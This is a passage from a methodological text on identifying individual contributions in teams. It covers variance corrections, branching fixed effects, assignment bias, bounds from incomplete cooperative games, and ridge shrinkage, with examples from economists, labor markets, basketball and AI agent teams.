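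The same happens in teams. If two economists write mostly with each other, the data give a much more precise estimate of the sum of their effects than of each effect separately. An error that raises one estimate lowers the other, so coauthors look less alike than they are. Bonhomme found that uncorrected estimates overstated the contribution of differences between economists to the variance of article quality by 33% for solo articles, 69% for two-author articles and 91% for three-author articles. They also understated sorting, and correction raised its share of the variance for two-author articles from 13% to 17%. The bias was larger when he included economists with fewer than five articles.

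### Correcting the estimated spread

The simplest correction subtracts the expected effect of noise from the variance of the estimates. If the estimates have a variance of 25 and their average squared standard error is 9, the corrected variance is 16. Andrews and colleagues (2008) do this for variances and covariances, assuming that luck has the same variance in every outcome. Bonhomme's version for teams lets the variance of luck differ by team size. He estimates it from the gaps between the outcomes and the additive model's predictions, adjusting for the number of effects the model fits.

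Equal variance is often unrealistic, since some tasks are much more predictable than others. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, therefore give every outcome its own noise variance. They estimate it as

yᵢ × (yᵢ − the prediction of yᵢ from a model fitted without it),

where yᵢ is the outcome. The prediction error includes the luck in yᵢ, while the luck in the prediction comes from other outcomes and is independent of it. The product therefore equals the noise variance on average. A single product is very imprecise and can be negative, but the correction combines a great many of them.

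This method requires every effect to remain identified when any one outcome is removed. The six-model record fails this requirement because only the user who tried M3 and M4 connects the two groups. Such cases can be found by computing each outcome's *leverage*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the outcome determines its own fitted value. At a leverage of 1, the model fits the outcome exactly, including its noise, so there is no prediction error from which to estimate the noise.

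Kline and colleagues used wage records from the Veneto region of Italy. To meet the requirement, they had to drop about half the firms and 30% of the workers. In the remaining data, the share of wage variance due to differences between firms depended heavily on the correction:

| Method | Share due to firms |
|---|---|
| No correction | 20% |
| Correction assuming equal noise | 16% |
| Correction with separate noise variances | 13% |

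The last method also gave a correlation of 0.28 between worker and firm effects, whereas the equal-noise correction had given a correlation near zero. In separate analyses of younger and older workers, the uncorrected estimates suggested negative sorting in both groups, and the corrected ones showed positive sorting in both. Results for other countries are similar. Bonhomme and colleagues report that correction lowered the firm share from 12–24% to 5–17% across five countries. The contribution of sorting was negative in three of the countries before correction and positive in all five afterward.

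If the same luck affects several outcomes, leaving out one outcome at a time is not enough. In a longer version of the Veneto data, Kline and colleagues had to leave out all of a worker's wages at the same firm together, because a good year there tended to be followed by another. The equivalent for AI agents is to leave out all runs of the same team on similar tasks together.

Errors shared between individuals also matter when someone uses the estimated effects in a further analysis, such as testing whether larger models contribute more. Kline and colleagues related firm effects to worker age and firm size. Standard errors computed as if the estimated firm effects were independent were at most half the correct size, and in one case about 1/24 of it.

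These corrections do not improve the estimate for any individual. After correction we may know that agents differ by less than they seemed to, but M3's effect is as uncertain as before.

### Splitting the record into independent branches

Published tables of individual effects rarely include all the information needed to judge their precision. Errors can be correlated between any two individuals, so a table of 10,000 individuals has about 50 million variances and covariances. In December 2025, Kline proposed releasing several independent sets of estimates instead, a method called *branching fixed effects*.

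The method divides the links in a two-sided record into *branches*. No two branches share a link, but each connects every individual, so each gives its own estimate of every contrast. A *spanning tree* connects everyone with the fewest possible links. Kline's procedure finds as many spanning trees as possible that share no links, then adds any leftover links to the last one.

Suppose there are four models, and each of the six pairs has users in common. One branch can contain the links M1–M2, M2–M3 and M3–M4, and the other M1–M3, M1–M4 and M2–M4. The first branch estimates the difference between M1 and M4 by adding the differences across its three links, and the second estimates it directly. If M1 is ahead of M4 by 5 in one estimate and behind by 3 in the other, the order of the two models is unsettled.

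We can also use the branches to estimate the true spread without a separate correction. For each individual, we multiply the deviation from the average in one branch by the deviation in the other, then average these products over all individuals. Luck is independent between the branches, so its contribution averages out to zero. A disagreement between two branches about a single individual is a much rougher guide because it is only one draw of the noise.

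Branching requires a well-connected record. The six-model record allows only one branch because only one link joins its two groups. More users of M3 and M4 would make that link more precise but not create a second branch, since all users of the same pair of models go into the same branch. In the Veneto data, Kline could build two branches for only 29% of the firms in the largest connected group, and four for 4%. In the sample with two branches, the uncorrected variance of firm effects was 22% too high.

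The remaining firms tend to be large, so the results may not apply to small ones. Some results also depend on which trees are chosen, so Kline averages over 100 random choices. A harder problem arises if the additive model is wrong, because the branches may then estimate different quantities, and their disagreement will reflect interactions as well as chance. Kline shows that this can make the estimated uncertainty either too large or too small.

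Where four branches were available, Kline used three to predict the estimates in the fourth. Averaging the three gave a mean squared error of 0.173. Pulling extreme estimates toward the middle, based on how well the branches had predicted each other, reduced the error to 0.044. This is strong evidence against ranking individuals by their raw estimates when data are limited.

Spanning trees apply to links between pairs. For larger teams, a developer can similarly divide the compositions into two sets that each pass the rank test for the contrasts of interest.

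### What to report before ranking anyone

Bonhomme and colleagues also recommend starting with a sample of large, well-connected firms and plotting how the estimate changes as a growing share of the workers who changed firms is removed. In a similar plot that Andrews and colleagues made in 2012 for three German regions, the correlation between worker and firm effects was low or negative in the thinnest samples and clearly positive in the full ones. If the curve is still rising at the full sample, more data would probably raise the estimate further.

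| Diagnostic | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Standard error of each contrast in the ranking | The gap is less than about twice its standard error |
| Exact variance divided by σ²/dᵢ | Values far above 1 |
| λ₂ and the lowest degrees | Either is close to zero |
| Highest leverage | A value near 1, so one outcome largely determines a comparison |
| Spread and sorting, before and after correction | A large change, or a change of sign |
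| The same results after removing random links | A steady drift as links are removed |
| Estimates from separate branches | The order of individuals reverses |
| Individuals dropped to make these checks possible | Mostly those with few outcomes |

Like the rank test, the second, third and fourth diagnostics need no outcomes.

Even a ranking that passes these checks involves many comparisons (190 pairs for twenty agents), so some gaps will exceed two standard errors by chance. It is safer to give each agent a range of possible ranks, using a stricter threshold than two standard errors, and to treat agents whose ranges overlap as tied.

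## Checking how members were assigned to teams and tasks

An estimate can pass the rank test and have a tiny standard error, yet still be wrong because of who got which work. Suppose A adds 30 points to any task and B adds 10. Hard tasks start at 40 points and easy ones at 70, which gives these expected scores:

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 80 |

If the manager gives A only hard tasks and B only easy ones, the record contains only A's 70 and B's 80, so A looks 10 points worse than B despite being 20 points better.

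The comparison fails because it needs *exogenous assignment*: given the members' effects, who works with whom must be unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. Bonhomme writes a team's outcome as its members' contributions plus a remainder ε, which collects everything else, and requires

E(ε | all team compositions, all individual effects) = μₙ,

where μₙ is a constant that may depend only on the team size n. In the example, the remainder averages 40 for A and 70 for B. Strong members may still seek each other out, as long as their reasons have nothing to do with the remainder.

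### Coverage within each task type

The rank test can detect this problem if the analyst adds a column for each task type. The record then gives two equations, a + h = 70 and b + e = 80, where h and e are the unknown starting points of hard and easy tasks. The contrast between A and B fails the test.

A single hard task for B would identify the difference between A and B, because B's expected score of 50 is 20 below A's. A third member who does both kinds of task can also identify it. If C scores 60 on hard tasks and 90 on easy ones, A is 10 ahead of C on the hard tasks and C is 10 ahead of B on the easy ones, so A is 20 ahead of B. This chain of comparisons assumes that hard tasks are equally hard for everybody.

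Even when both members have done both kinds of task, their overall averages can mislead. If 90% of A's tasks are hard and 90% of B's are easy, A averages 73 and B averages 77, even though A averages 20 more than B on each kind of task. The two members therefore have to be compared within each kind.

The task types must also reflect what the manager knew when assigning tasks. Suppose the manager gives A the worst of the hard tasks, which start at 30. A then averages 60 on hard tasks, and A's lead over B within that type shrinks from 20 to 10. Rothstein (2009) likewise found that even the best feasible estimates of teachers' value-added may be substantially biased, and that the size of the bias depends on how much information was available for assigning students to classrooms. If software assigns tasks to agents by predicted difficulty, its developer should therefore log each prediction and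 compare agents on tasks with similar predictions.

### Teams that form around promising projects

People who choose their own teams often know something about the project before joining. Suppose A's solo papers average 10 points. B never works alone and joins A only for ideas that both know to be worth 5 extra points. If B's true effect is 10 points, their joint papers average 25, and the additive model estimates B's effect as 15.

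Badev models how such choices produce the recorded teams. An economist can join or stay on a team only if every member would rather remain than leave or do a solo project. Otherwise, members who prefer those alternatives leave, and the team changes or dissolves. In the Federal Reserve data, each violation of this rule makes a set of teams about 29% less likely. Without the rule, the model produced 26% more memberships that people would prefer to quit than the data contain.

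The recorded teams are therefore mostly ones that suited all their members. This biases the estimates if the members were attracted by the project's prospects, but not if they were attracted by each other's ability. Luck can also determine how long a team lasts. If two colleagues split up after one unlucky paper, that paper is their whole joint record, while a luckier pair writes more papers and its luck averages out.

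Some teams in Badev's data look assigned rather than chosen by their members. For example, according to the model, three of the five coauthors on a 2014 paper about short-term safe assets would have done better alone. Assigned teams can be more informative about individual contributions than chosen ones, if whoever assigned them did not match people to projects based on how well the projects were expected to do.

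### Records that keep only good results

The assumption can also fail after the work is finished, because of which projects are recorded. *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links*, which studies economists' publications, assumes that a project appears only if its quality reaches a threshold, set at zero. The data therefore include neither an unpublished project's quality nor its team. If a failed project appeared with a score of zero, its team composition would at least be known.

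The model multiplies the sum of two authors' solo effects by the scaling factor described earlier, here called λ, and adds normally distributed luck to both solo and joint projects. We can illustrate the bias by simplifying luck to plus or minus 4 with equal chance. If two authors each have an effect of 3 and λ is 1, their solo projects come out at 7 or −1, and only the 7s are published. Their joint projects come out at 10 or 2, so all are published and average 6. Estimating λ from the published projects then gives 6/(7 + 7), or 0.43. Because the failed solo projects are missing, the authors' solo effects look larger than they are, and working together appears to add less.

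Nobody can count the missing papers, but *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links* tests for them indirectly. If no papers are missing, the quality of a joint paper minus λ times the authors' combined solo quality averages zero, however well connected the authors are. If unlucky papers disappear, luck affects who looks well connected, so this difference can vary with the authors' connections. In a sample of 15,875 economists, 25,047 joint papers and 50,094 solo papers from 1997 to 2020, the test rejects the hypothesis that no papers are missing (p = 0.038). The rejection could also mean that the additive model is wrong, since the test assumes it.

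Correcting for the missing papers raised the estimate of λ from 0.584 to 0.651. For two equally good authors, the gain in quality from working together is 2λ − 1, so the estimated gain rose from 17% to 30%. The evidence for a change this large is weak, because the uncorrected estimate is the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the corrected λ (0.584 to 0.718). The direction of the bias is more certain. In simulations with a true λ of 0.70, ignoring the missing projects gave an estimate of about 0.63 with either 1,000 or 10,000 authors. The correction removed nearly all of this bias in those networks, but not in a network of 100 authors.

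Developers of AI agents create the same problem when they delete crashed runs or save only successful ones. An agent that either does well or crashes will then look excellent. If developers keep every run, with its members and a failure code, they don't need a correction that depends on the distribution of luck.

### Learning, order and members who change

Bonhomme also assumes that luck is independent from one occasion to the next and that, luck aside, a team's output depends only on who is in it. This rules out learning together. If A and B average 10 on their first tasks and 14 once they know each other's habits, and C joins at that point, C will get credit for the extra 4. Adding a column for how often the members have worked together can separate C's contribution from the effect of experience, but only if some teams gained experience without C or had C from the start.

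The order in which agents try tasks can matter even when no agent learns. If a manager always tries agent M1 first and passes only its failures to M2, M2 gets harder tasks than M1. Randomizing which agent goes first fixes this.

Individual effects must also stay constant, so Bonhomme uses at most five consecutive years of data. The gain from teamwork can change too. *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links* estimates it at 9% for economists from 1997 to 2003 and 35% from 2004 to 2020.

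A provider can change an AI model without changing its name. Suppose an update raises M1's effect from 20 to 35, and H1 worked with M1 only before the update and H2 only after it. If the log lists M1 as one member, H2 will look 15 points better than an equally good H1. Giving each version its own column removes this error but also the link between H1 and H2. Comparing them then requires somebody who worked with both versions, or a rerun with the old one. If the provider does not announce updates, giving M1 the same solo tasks every week can reveal them.

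### Trends before a move

When a member moves between teams, comparing results before and after the move provides some evidence about how members were assigned. Labor economists developed most checks of this kind for workers who change firms.

One check is to plot the team's results from before a member was replaced. Suppose C and D are equally good, and the team normally averages 20 with either of them. After an unlucky spell at 14, the manager replaces C with D. The bad luck ends, the average returns to 20, and D seems to have added 6. The plot would show the dip before D joined.

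*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) subtracts each professor's own linear trend before estimating the effect of a move, because professors may move after their performance has risen or declined. This accounts for steady drift but not for a sudden dip. Subtracting a trend fitted to years before and after a move can also remove part of the move's effect.

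Flat results before a move do not rule out selection based on expected future conditions. A manager who knows that an easy contract starts in June can bring in D that month, and the results through May will not show that the contract influenced the timing.

### Symmetry of gains and losses

If D is 3 points better than C, replacing C with D should raise the team's score by 3, and replacing D with C should lower it by 3. But suppose managers make only replacements that suit the team's next project, and this better fit adds 2 points each time. The gain becomes 5 and the loss 1. This difference suggests that the moves were selective.

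Jinkins and Morin (2017), in *Job-to-Job Transitions, Sorting, and Wage Growth*, ran this check on Danish records of 1.6 million workers. They sorted jobs into quarters by coworkers' average wage and found that workers who moved up gained more than workers who moved down lost. They attribute this to people accepting a job at a lower-paying firm only if it suits them unusually well. The data for workers hired from unemployment passed the check, perhaps because these workers accept nearly any offer. The equivalent in team data would be to look first at replacements that nobody chose, such as those caused by illness.

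Many other records pass such checks. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wage estimation, found flat wages before moves and roughly symmetric gains and losses, and took the symmetry as support for the additive model. Two other papers from 2026 show that passing is weak evidence.

Sorkin and Warwar (2026), in *Paired movers*, simulated a labor market in which workers choose jobs partly for how well they match, so exogenous assignment fails by design. They used a related check of whether differences between firm effects predict movers' changes in pay. A coefficient of 1 passes the check, and the simulated data gave 0.99. But among workers who moved directly from job to job, the coefficient was only 0.57. These workers had larger increases in both firm effects and pay than workers who moved through unemployment, and pooling the two groups hid the failure. A check is therefore worth repeating separately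 for different kinds of moves.

Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026), in *Do Firm Effects Add Up?*, identify another gap. Symmetry compares only moves there and back. Consider these changes in a team's outcome:

| Replacement | Change | Reverse replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C by D | +2 | D by C | −2 |
| D by E | +3 | E by D | −3 |
| C by E | +1 | E by C | −1 |

Every row is symmetric, but going from C to E through D adds 5, while going directly adds 1, so no set of individual effects fits all the changes. Huang and colleagues show that the number of independent checks is the number of different moves (counting each direction separately) minus the number of firms, plus 1. With members in place of firms, that gives 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. Symmetry covers three of these checks but not the fourth, which is whether the direct and indirect routes from C to E add the same amount.

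The indirect routes matter because fixed-effect estimates rely heavily on them. In wage data from Veneto, Huang and colleagues found that chains of only comparable firms received on average 9.7% of the weight in a contrast between two firms. A joint test of all the checks rejected the claim that different chains give the same answer. Plots that group moves into bins can miss such conflicts because positive and negative errors cancel within a bin.

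Passing all of these checks is not enough to establish causal effects. The gains of workers who moved must also match what a randomly drawn worker would have gained. Huang and colleagues show that this condition has no testable implications, so an analyst has to defend it by explaining how the moves came about.

In a counterpart to the earlier swap test, Sorkin and Warwar follow pairs of workers who both move from one firm to the same other firm. Under the additive model, the pay gap between them should stay the same on average. In Brazil, a gap of 10% at the old firm predicted a gap of only about 7% at the new one, compared with 9.6% for pairs who did not move. This shows that effects depend on the match between worker and firm, but it does not by itself show that people choose jobs for the match. Match effects could also exist under random assignment, where they would average out when we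 compare firms.

### Placebo effects of future teammates

A member who has not yet joined a team cannot have affected its current outcomes, so we can add columns for each team's future members and test whether their estimated effects on those outcomes are zero. If teams do better in the month before D joins, D may be choosing teams that are already improving.

Like the trend check, this check cannot detect assignments based on news that has not yet affected results. It can also raise a false alarm if D advised the team before joining, or if the same lucky results entered both the estimate of D's effect and the test.

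A dispute about teachers shows how hard such tests can be to interpret. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff treated teachers' moves between schools and grades as a natural experiment and concluded that the sorting of students creates negligible bias in value-added scores. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2017) challenged this by showing that when teachers with higher value-added arrived, students' scores from earlier years also tended to be higher, which the new teachers could not have caused. But this correlation can appear without sorting if those earlier scores were also used to estimate the teachers' value-added. A placebo test is most convincing when the estimate of D's effect uses none of the results being tested.

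### Repeated random assignment

With random assignment, researchers don't have to guess why people joined their teams. Weidmann and Deming (2021) used it in *Team Players* to test whether some people improve their teams by more than their own skill at the task would predict.

Participants first took individual tests of memory, pattern recognition and optimization (searching for the highest value of an unknown function). They then visited the laboratory twice, and on each visit they worked in two teams of three on group versions of the same tasks. The final sample had 255 people in 343 teams, and each person worked in three or four usable teams.

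At the start of a session, the experimenters divided participants into thirds by their individual scores. Participants then drew balls from bags to form teams with one member from each third. This kept the teams' total skill similar and limited how often the same people worked together again. The experimenters also standardized team scores within each set of problems, so a harder set or more practice did not raise or lower anyone's results.

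The analysis had three steps:

1. Predict each team's score on each task from its members' individual scores on that task.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score and average the differences across tasks.
3. Average the results over all of a person's teams to get that person's team player index.

The repetition is essential because if a person works in only one team, nobody can tell whether the team's surplus is due to that person, a teammate or how the three got along.

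Someone one standard deviation better as a team player raised team performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. To test whether chance could explain the team-player effect, Weidmann and Deming simulated 5,000 other allocations of people to teams, and only 2.6% of them produced a larger effect. Without the adjustment for individual skill, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which is the full benefit of getting a better teammate.

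The index correlated with a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.16) but not detectably with IQ (0.05). The IQ result deserves some caution because the experimenters gave every team one member from each third of the skill ranking. The three thirds therefore had the same average surplus in every complete session, whatever their members were like, so the experiment could show little about whether skilled people as a group are better team players than less skilled ones.

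Evidence from a new task was mixed. In 85 teams that also solved a code-breaking puzzle, the members' average index predicted the score only weakly (p = 0.19), but teams with at least one very good team player did better (p = 0.04).

The experiment provides good evidence that team players exist, but it does not reliably identify them. Each person worked in at most four teams, which makes the individual indices noisy, so Weidmann and Deming focus on how much people differ. The tasks were also short and simple, and gave teams little opportunity to learn the way long-standing teams do. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) have since applied the same approach to managers, randomly assigning each one to several teams.

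A developer of AI agents can do this far more easily, by assigning agents to teams and teams to tasks at random. The assignment should happen after the tasks are known, and nobody should be able to override it, since a manager who moves important tasks away from weak teams brings back the original problem.

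## What can be reported when contributions are not identified

When a record fails the rank test and nobody can collect more data, the safest results to report are the contrasts and totals that the record does identify. With an assumption about how members can affect a team, we can also give a range for each individual effect. To give a single number for each person, we need a stronger assumption, which we usually cannot confirm from the recorded outcomes.

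### Contrasts and credit for groups

In the four-member record, D's lead over C is identified. The combined effect of A and B is also identified if there is no baseline. The rank test works for group totals too, using a target row with a 1 for each member of the group and a 0 for everyone else. In the ring of AB, BC, CD and DA, the combined effect of A and B passes this test, but the combined effect of A and C fails.

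If two members always appear together, the simplest solution is to merge their columns and report one effect for the pair. *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (2020) notes that basketball analysts face the same problem with players who are usually on court together. A coach can still use the merged effect to decide whether to keep the pair together.

Merging two people into one party matters more when their combined share determines their pay. Suppose A and B obtain 10 together, C obtains 2 alone, and all three obtain 18. If A and B count as one party, the Shapley value splits the extra 6 points equally between the two parties, so the pair gets 13 and C gets 5. If they count as two people, the split depends on what AC and BC would obtain, which nobody has observed. C gets half of any gain that comes from working with just one of them and a third of any gain that needs all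 three. If no interaction is negative, C's share is between 4 and 5, and the pair's is between 13 and 14. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) develops values for groups rather than single players. Anyone who uses a group value should state whether the group counts as one party.

### Bounds on individual effects

If A and B always average 10 together and neither can lower a team's result, each contributes between 0 and 10. These *bounds* are wide, but they rule out the split in which A contributes 14 and B lowers the team's result by 4.

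Results from other team compositions can narrow the range of possible individual effects. In the earlier table of two humans and two AI systems, the pairs H1–M1, H1–M2, H2–M1 and H2–M2 averaged 10, 8, 7 and 5. If no effect is negative, H1's effect is at most 8, because H1 and M2 average 8 together, and at least 3, because H1's effect is 3 points higher than H2's.

| Member | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
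|---|---|---|
| H1 | 3 | 8 |
| H2 | 0 | 5 |
| M1 | 2 | 7 |
| M2 | 0 | 5 |

The ranges for H1 and H2 overlap, yet H1 is ahead by exactly 3 in every solution. Contrasts therefore need their own bounds, because subtracting one person's range from another's makes them look much less certain than they are. For larger records, a linear program can find the lowest and highest value of any effect or contrast across all the sets of effects that fit the recorded averages.

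These bounds assume that no member lowers the team's result. If B might lower it by up to 4 points, A's upper bound rises from 10 to 14. In the simulated cooking data of Franzmeyer and colleagues, a quarter of the agents worked against their partners, so a lower limit of zero would have been wrong for the agents a developer most wants to find. Chance variation also widens the range. If the pair's average of 10 has a standard error of 0.2, a cautious upper bound for A is about 10.4, even if B does no harm.

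### Games with missing coalition values

Bounds can be computed without the additive model. Game theorists call a game *incomplete* or *partially defined* if some of its coalition values are unknown. A *completion* keeps the known values and assigns values to the remaining coalitions so that the whole game satisfies a stated assumption. Each completion has its own Shapley values, and the range of a player's Shapley value across completions gives the bounds for that player.

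Three assumptions are common, and each is stronger than the one before if outcomes cannot be negative:

- *Monotonicity*: adding a member never lowers a team's outcome.
- *Superadditivity*: two teams with no members in common obtain at least as much together as they do separately. Masuya and Inuiguchi (2012), in *Fundamental Study for the Theory of Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information*, built their theory of incomplete games on this assumption.
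- *Positivity*: no interaction does harm, so every Harsanyi dividend is zero or more.

*A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems* (Černý, 2025) gives an example in which players A, B and C each obtain 1 alone. AC and BC obtain 3 each and ABC obtains 7, but the value of AB, x, is missing. The Shapley values are then 11/6 + x/6 for A and for B, and 10/3 − x/3 for C.

| Assumption | Value of AB | Shapley value of A, and of B | Shapley value of C |
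|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 1 to 7 | 2.00 to 3.00 | 1.00 to 3.00 |
| Superadditivity | 2 to 6 | 2.17 to 2.83 | 1.33 to 2.67 |
| Positivity | 2 to 4 | 2.17 to 2.50 | 2.00 to 2.67 |
| A and B do not interact | 2 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Unknown dividends are equal | 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Under superadditivity, AB obtains at least 2 points, the sum of what A and B obtain alone. It obtains at most 6, because C obtains 1 alone and the full group obtains 7.

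Úradník, Sychrovský and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games*, apply the same reasoning to games of any size in which the solo values and the full group's value are known. A missing team's lower limit is the highest total value from splitting it into recorded teams. Its upper limit is found by taking the value of a larger recorded team and subtracting the least that the other members could obtain. A member's Shapley value is highest when all missing teams with that member are at their upper limits and all those without are at their lower limits, and they prove that this completion is always superadditive. Finding the lowest Shapley value usually requires a linear program, because setting several missing teams to their upper limits at once can break superadditivity.

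These upper bounds cannot all be reached at once. If A, B and C each claimed their highest value under superadditivity, they would ask for 8.33 points out of 7, so an employer who publishes only the upper bounds risks a dispute. Úradník and colleagues call the excess the utopian gap and show that it is zero only when a single completion remains.

An assumption can also settle which of two members ranks higher. In the earlier example, with AB = 10, AC = 8, BC = 6 and a trio value of 12, the unknown solo values allowed two opposite Shapley rankings. Superadditivity limits those solo values. Because B and C obtain 6 together and the trio obtains 12, A obtains at most 6 alone. In the same way, B obtains at most 4 and C at most 2. If solo values also cannot be negative, A's Shapley value is 1 to 5 points above C's, which rules out the reversed ranking. With monotonicity alone, C's value could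 still be up to 1 point above A's.

It is important to ask whether superadditivity is plausible, because for many teams it isn't. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* includes a game in which two players obtain 1 each when alone and also 1 together. Two AI agents that find the same errors are in this situation. The game is monotone but not superadditive, since superadditivity would require the pair to obtain at least 2. Even monotonicity fails if an extra member reduces the team's output, for example by adding meetings.

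If no completion of the record satisfies an assumption, either the assumption is wrong for that team or luck has distorted the averages. *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games* (2020) points out that some incomplete games have superadditive completions but no convex ones, where convex means that members add at least as much to larger teams as to smaller ones. Finding a completion that satisfies an assumption is only weak evidence for it, because a sparse record is compatible with almost any assumption.

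Some records leave bounds too wide to use. A coordinating agent O may take part in every run, so the log never shows what the others would achieve without it. *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* (2023) derives the range of Shapley values for such records. Suppose O obtains 2 alone, 8 with A, 6 with B and 12 with both. Under monotonicity, O's Shapley value could be anything from 0.67, if A and B would do just as well without it, to 7, if they would achieve nothing. *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (2022) proves that there is no finite range under an assumption called 1-convexity when only the solo values and the full group's value are known.

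Černý's proposal, the uniform-dividend value, gives a single number. It divides unexplained surplus equally among coalitions that cannot be distinguished from the record because exactly the same recorded teams contain them. In the example, the solo values and the gains of AC and BC explain 5 of the full group's 7 points. The dividends of AB and ABC must add up to the other 2, so the method sets each to 1. Černý proves that the result is the average Shapley value over all positive completions, provided that the record includes the full group and the overlap of any two recorded teams. About 14% of the possible records for four players meet the second condition, but none of 2 million random records for six players did. The value was nevertheless unique in about 72% of those six-player records.

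An average over completions is a reasonable convention for dividing money when everyone accepts it in advance. But it treats every completion as equally likely, which the observed data don't support, so the range across completions should be reported next to the average.

### Shrinkage and the equal split

Most analysts use software that returns one number per person, often by *ridge regression*. It chooses the individual effects that minimize

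sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of squared individual effects,

where λ is a penalty that pulls, or *shrinks*, the effects toward zero. For A and B, who average 10 over m occasions together, the solution is

a = b = 10m/(2m + λ).

With four occasions and a penalty of 2, the estimated effects of A and B are 4 each. As the penalty goes to zero, both estimates approach 5, whether the true effects are 9 and 1 or 14 and −4. Every split of 10 fits the record equally well, so the penalty determines the split, and the equal split has the smallest sum of squares (50, compared with 82 for 9 and 1). If the penalty on A's effect were a quarter of the penalty on B's, the estimates from the same record would approach 8 and 2 as both penalties went to zero.

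The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that all effects are scattered around zero with the same variance. The record provides information about the sum of A's and B's effects but none about their difference. If each effect has a prior standard deviation of 5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 7.1 both before the first task and after the millionth. Comparing the standard deviations before and after seeing the data is a quick way to detect an estimate that comes entirely from the prior.

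In two-sided data, the artifact is harder to spot. A tiny penalty gives the humans in the earlier table effects of 5.25 and 2.25, and the AI systems 4.75 and 2.75. If H1 also works with a third system and they average 9, H1's estimate rises from 5.25 to 6, although the new result gives no information about how H1's contribution compares with any system's. The estimate rises only because the penalty now applies to one more system's effect.

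Sports analysts have used this method the longest. In 2004, Rosenbaum turned basketball's plus-minus into a regression that adjusts each player's rating for everyone else on court. The estimates were extremely noisy because the same players often appear together. *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing* (Sill, 2010) added the ridge penalty, and *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) describes the result as the standard in NBA analytics. It adds that the penalty guarantees a unique solution however much the players overlap. Getting a solution is therefore no evidence that the players' individual contributions are identified.

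*Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) defends the equal split, calling identical ratings "intuitively correct" for two center backs who always play together. Identical ratings are a fair starting guess when nothing else is known about the two players, but a club that buys one of them because of the rating may get the one who contributed less. The lasso, which penalizes absolute instead of squared effects, doesn't produce a consistent guess. If the players' combined effect is 10, every split that gives each of them between 0 and 10 has the same lasso penalty, so the answer can depend on the software's search method.

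The best argument for shrinkage is that it predicts well. Suppose the true effects of members A and B are 9 and 1, but we do not know who has which. Predicting 5 for A is off by 4 either way, for a squared error of 16. Guessing 9 for A is right half the time and off by 8 the other half, for an average squared error of 32.

Sill found that the penalty also improved predictions of real games that were not used to estimate the ratings. According to *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026), it reduced the typical error in the predicted winning margin from 12.01 to 11.47 points. Sill describes this as nearly doubling the accuracy of the ratings. The error fell by only 4.5%, but much of the error in any single game is luck that no player rating could remove. The test also used the actual lineups and numbers of possessions, so it was not a forecast made before the game.

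*Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (He and Robin, 2026) studies the method for workers and firms. The paper simulates two thinly connected labor markets with known effects and about 10,000 wage observations each. The "corrected" column gives the ordinary estimates minus the expected effect of noise.

| | Truth | Ordinary regression | Corrected | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
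| **Sparser market** | | | | |
| Squared error on new data | | 7.48 | | 2.13 |
| Correlation of worker and firm effects | 0.25 | −0.84 | | 0.34 |
| Share of wage variance due to workers | 43% | 317% | −5% | 26% |
| **Denser market** | | | | |
| Squared error on new data | | 3.66 | | 2.12 |
| Correlation of worker and firm effects | 0.21 | −0.39 | | 0.33 |
| Share of wage variance due to workers | 44% | 98% | 41% | 29% |

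Ridge predicted new wages far better in both markets, but it understated the differences between workers because it pulls large effects down and small ones up. In the denser market, the corrected estimate of the workers' share was much closer to the truth. Neither approach recovers a particular worker's effect. He and Robin emphasize that with only a few observations per worker, no individual effect can be estimated consistently, even if the overall distribution can be approximated well.

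The choice also matters in their French wage data. The estimated share of wage variance due to sorting was −32% with ordinary regression and +11% with ridge. In a better-connected part of the data, ridge still gave 10%, but a leave-out correction gave about 1%. Anyone who reports only the ridge figure would be overconfident about how strongly high-wage workers sort into high-wage firms.

Shrinkage also doesn't help with interactions between teammates. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* warns that shrinkage reduces sampling noise but cannot establish that a player's contribution will persist with other teammates. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (2024) gives the example of two players who excel together and do worse apart. An additive rating may place both near the middle, which is too low for when they play together and too high for when they play apart.

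Anyone who publishes ridge estimates should report the penalty, as the course notes *STATS 50 Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus* recommend, because the estimates depend on it. Marking every effect that fails the rank test is also worthwhile.

### Pooling agents that seem alike

Franzmeyer and colleagues fill the gaps by assuming that some agents are similar enough to count as one individual. They distinguish four kinds of dataset:

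| Dataset | What can be calculated from outcomes |
|---|---|
| All groups of all sizes | Shapley values and Exchange Values |
| All groups, but only of certain sizes | Exchange Values |
| Only some groups of the permitted sizes | Estimates of Exchange Values, often poor |
| Every participant has a new identity each time | Credit for whole groups only |

Large datasets are almost always of the last two kinds. In one of the experiments, the agents could form about a billion different groups.

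For incomplete data, the method assigns the agents to a small number of clusters and treats all agents in a cluster as the same individual. Each cluster then has many more appearances than any of its members, and its Exchange Value applies to all of them. The method picks the assignment with the largest variance in Exchange Values across agents. This is meant to separate strong agents from weak ones, because mixing them in one cluster averages away their differences.

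We can try this on the ring of four, where no individual effect is identified. Suppose AB = 16, BC = 10, CD = 4 and DA = 10, and use a cluster's average outcome as a stand-in for its Exchange Value. If A and B form one cluster and C and D the other, the averages are 13 and 7. If A is paired with C or D instead, both clusters average 10. The method therefore groups A with B and C with D. Effects of 8 each for A and B and 2 each for C and D fit all four outcomes exactly.

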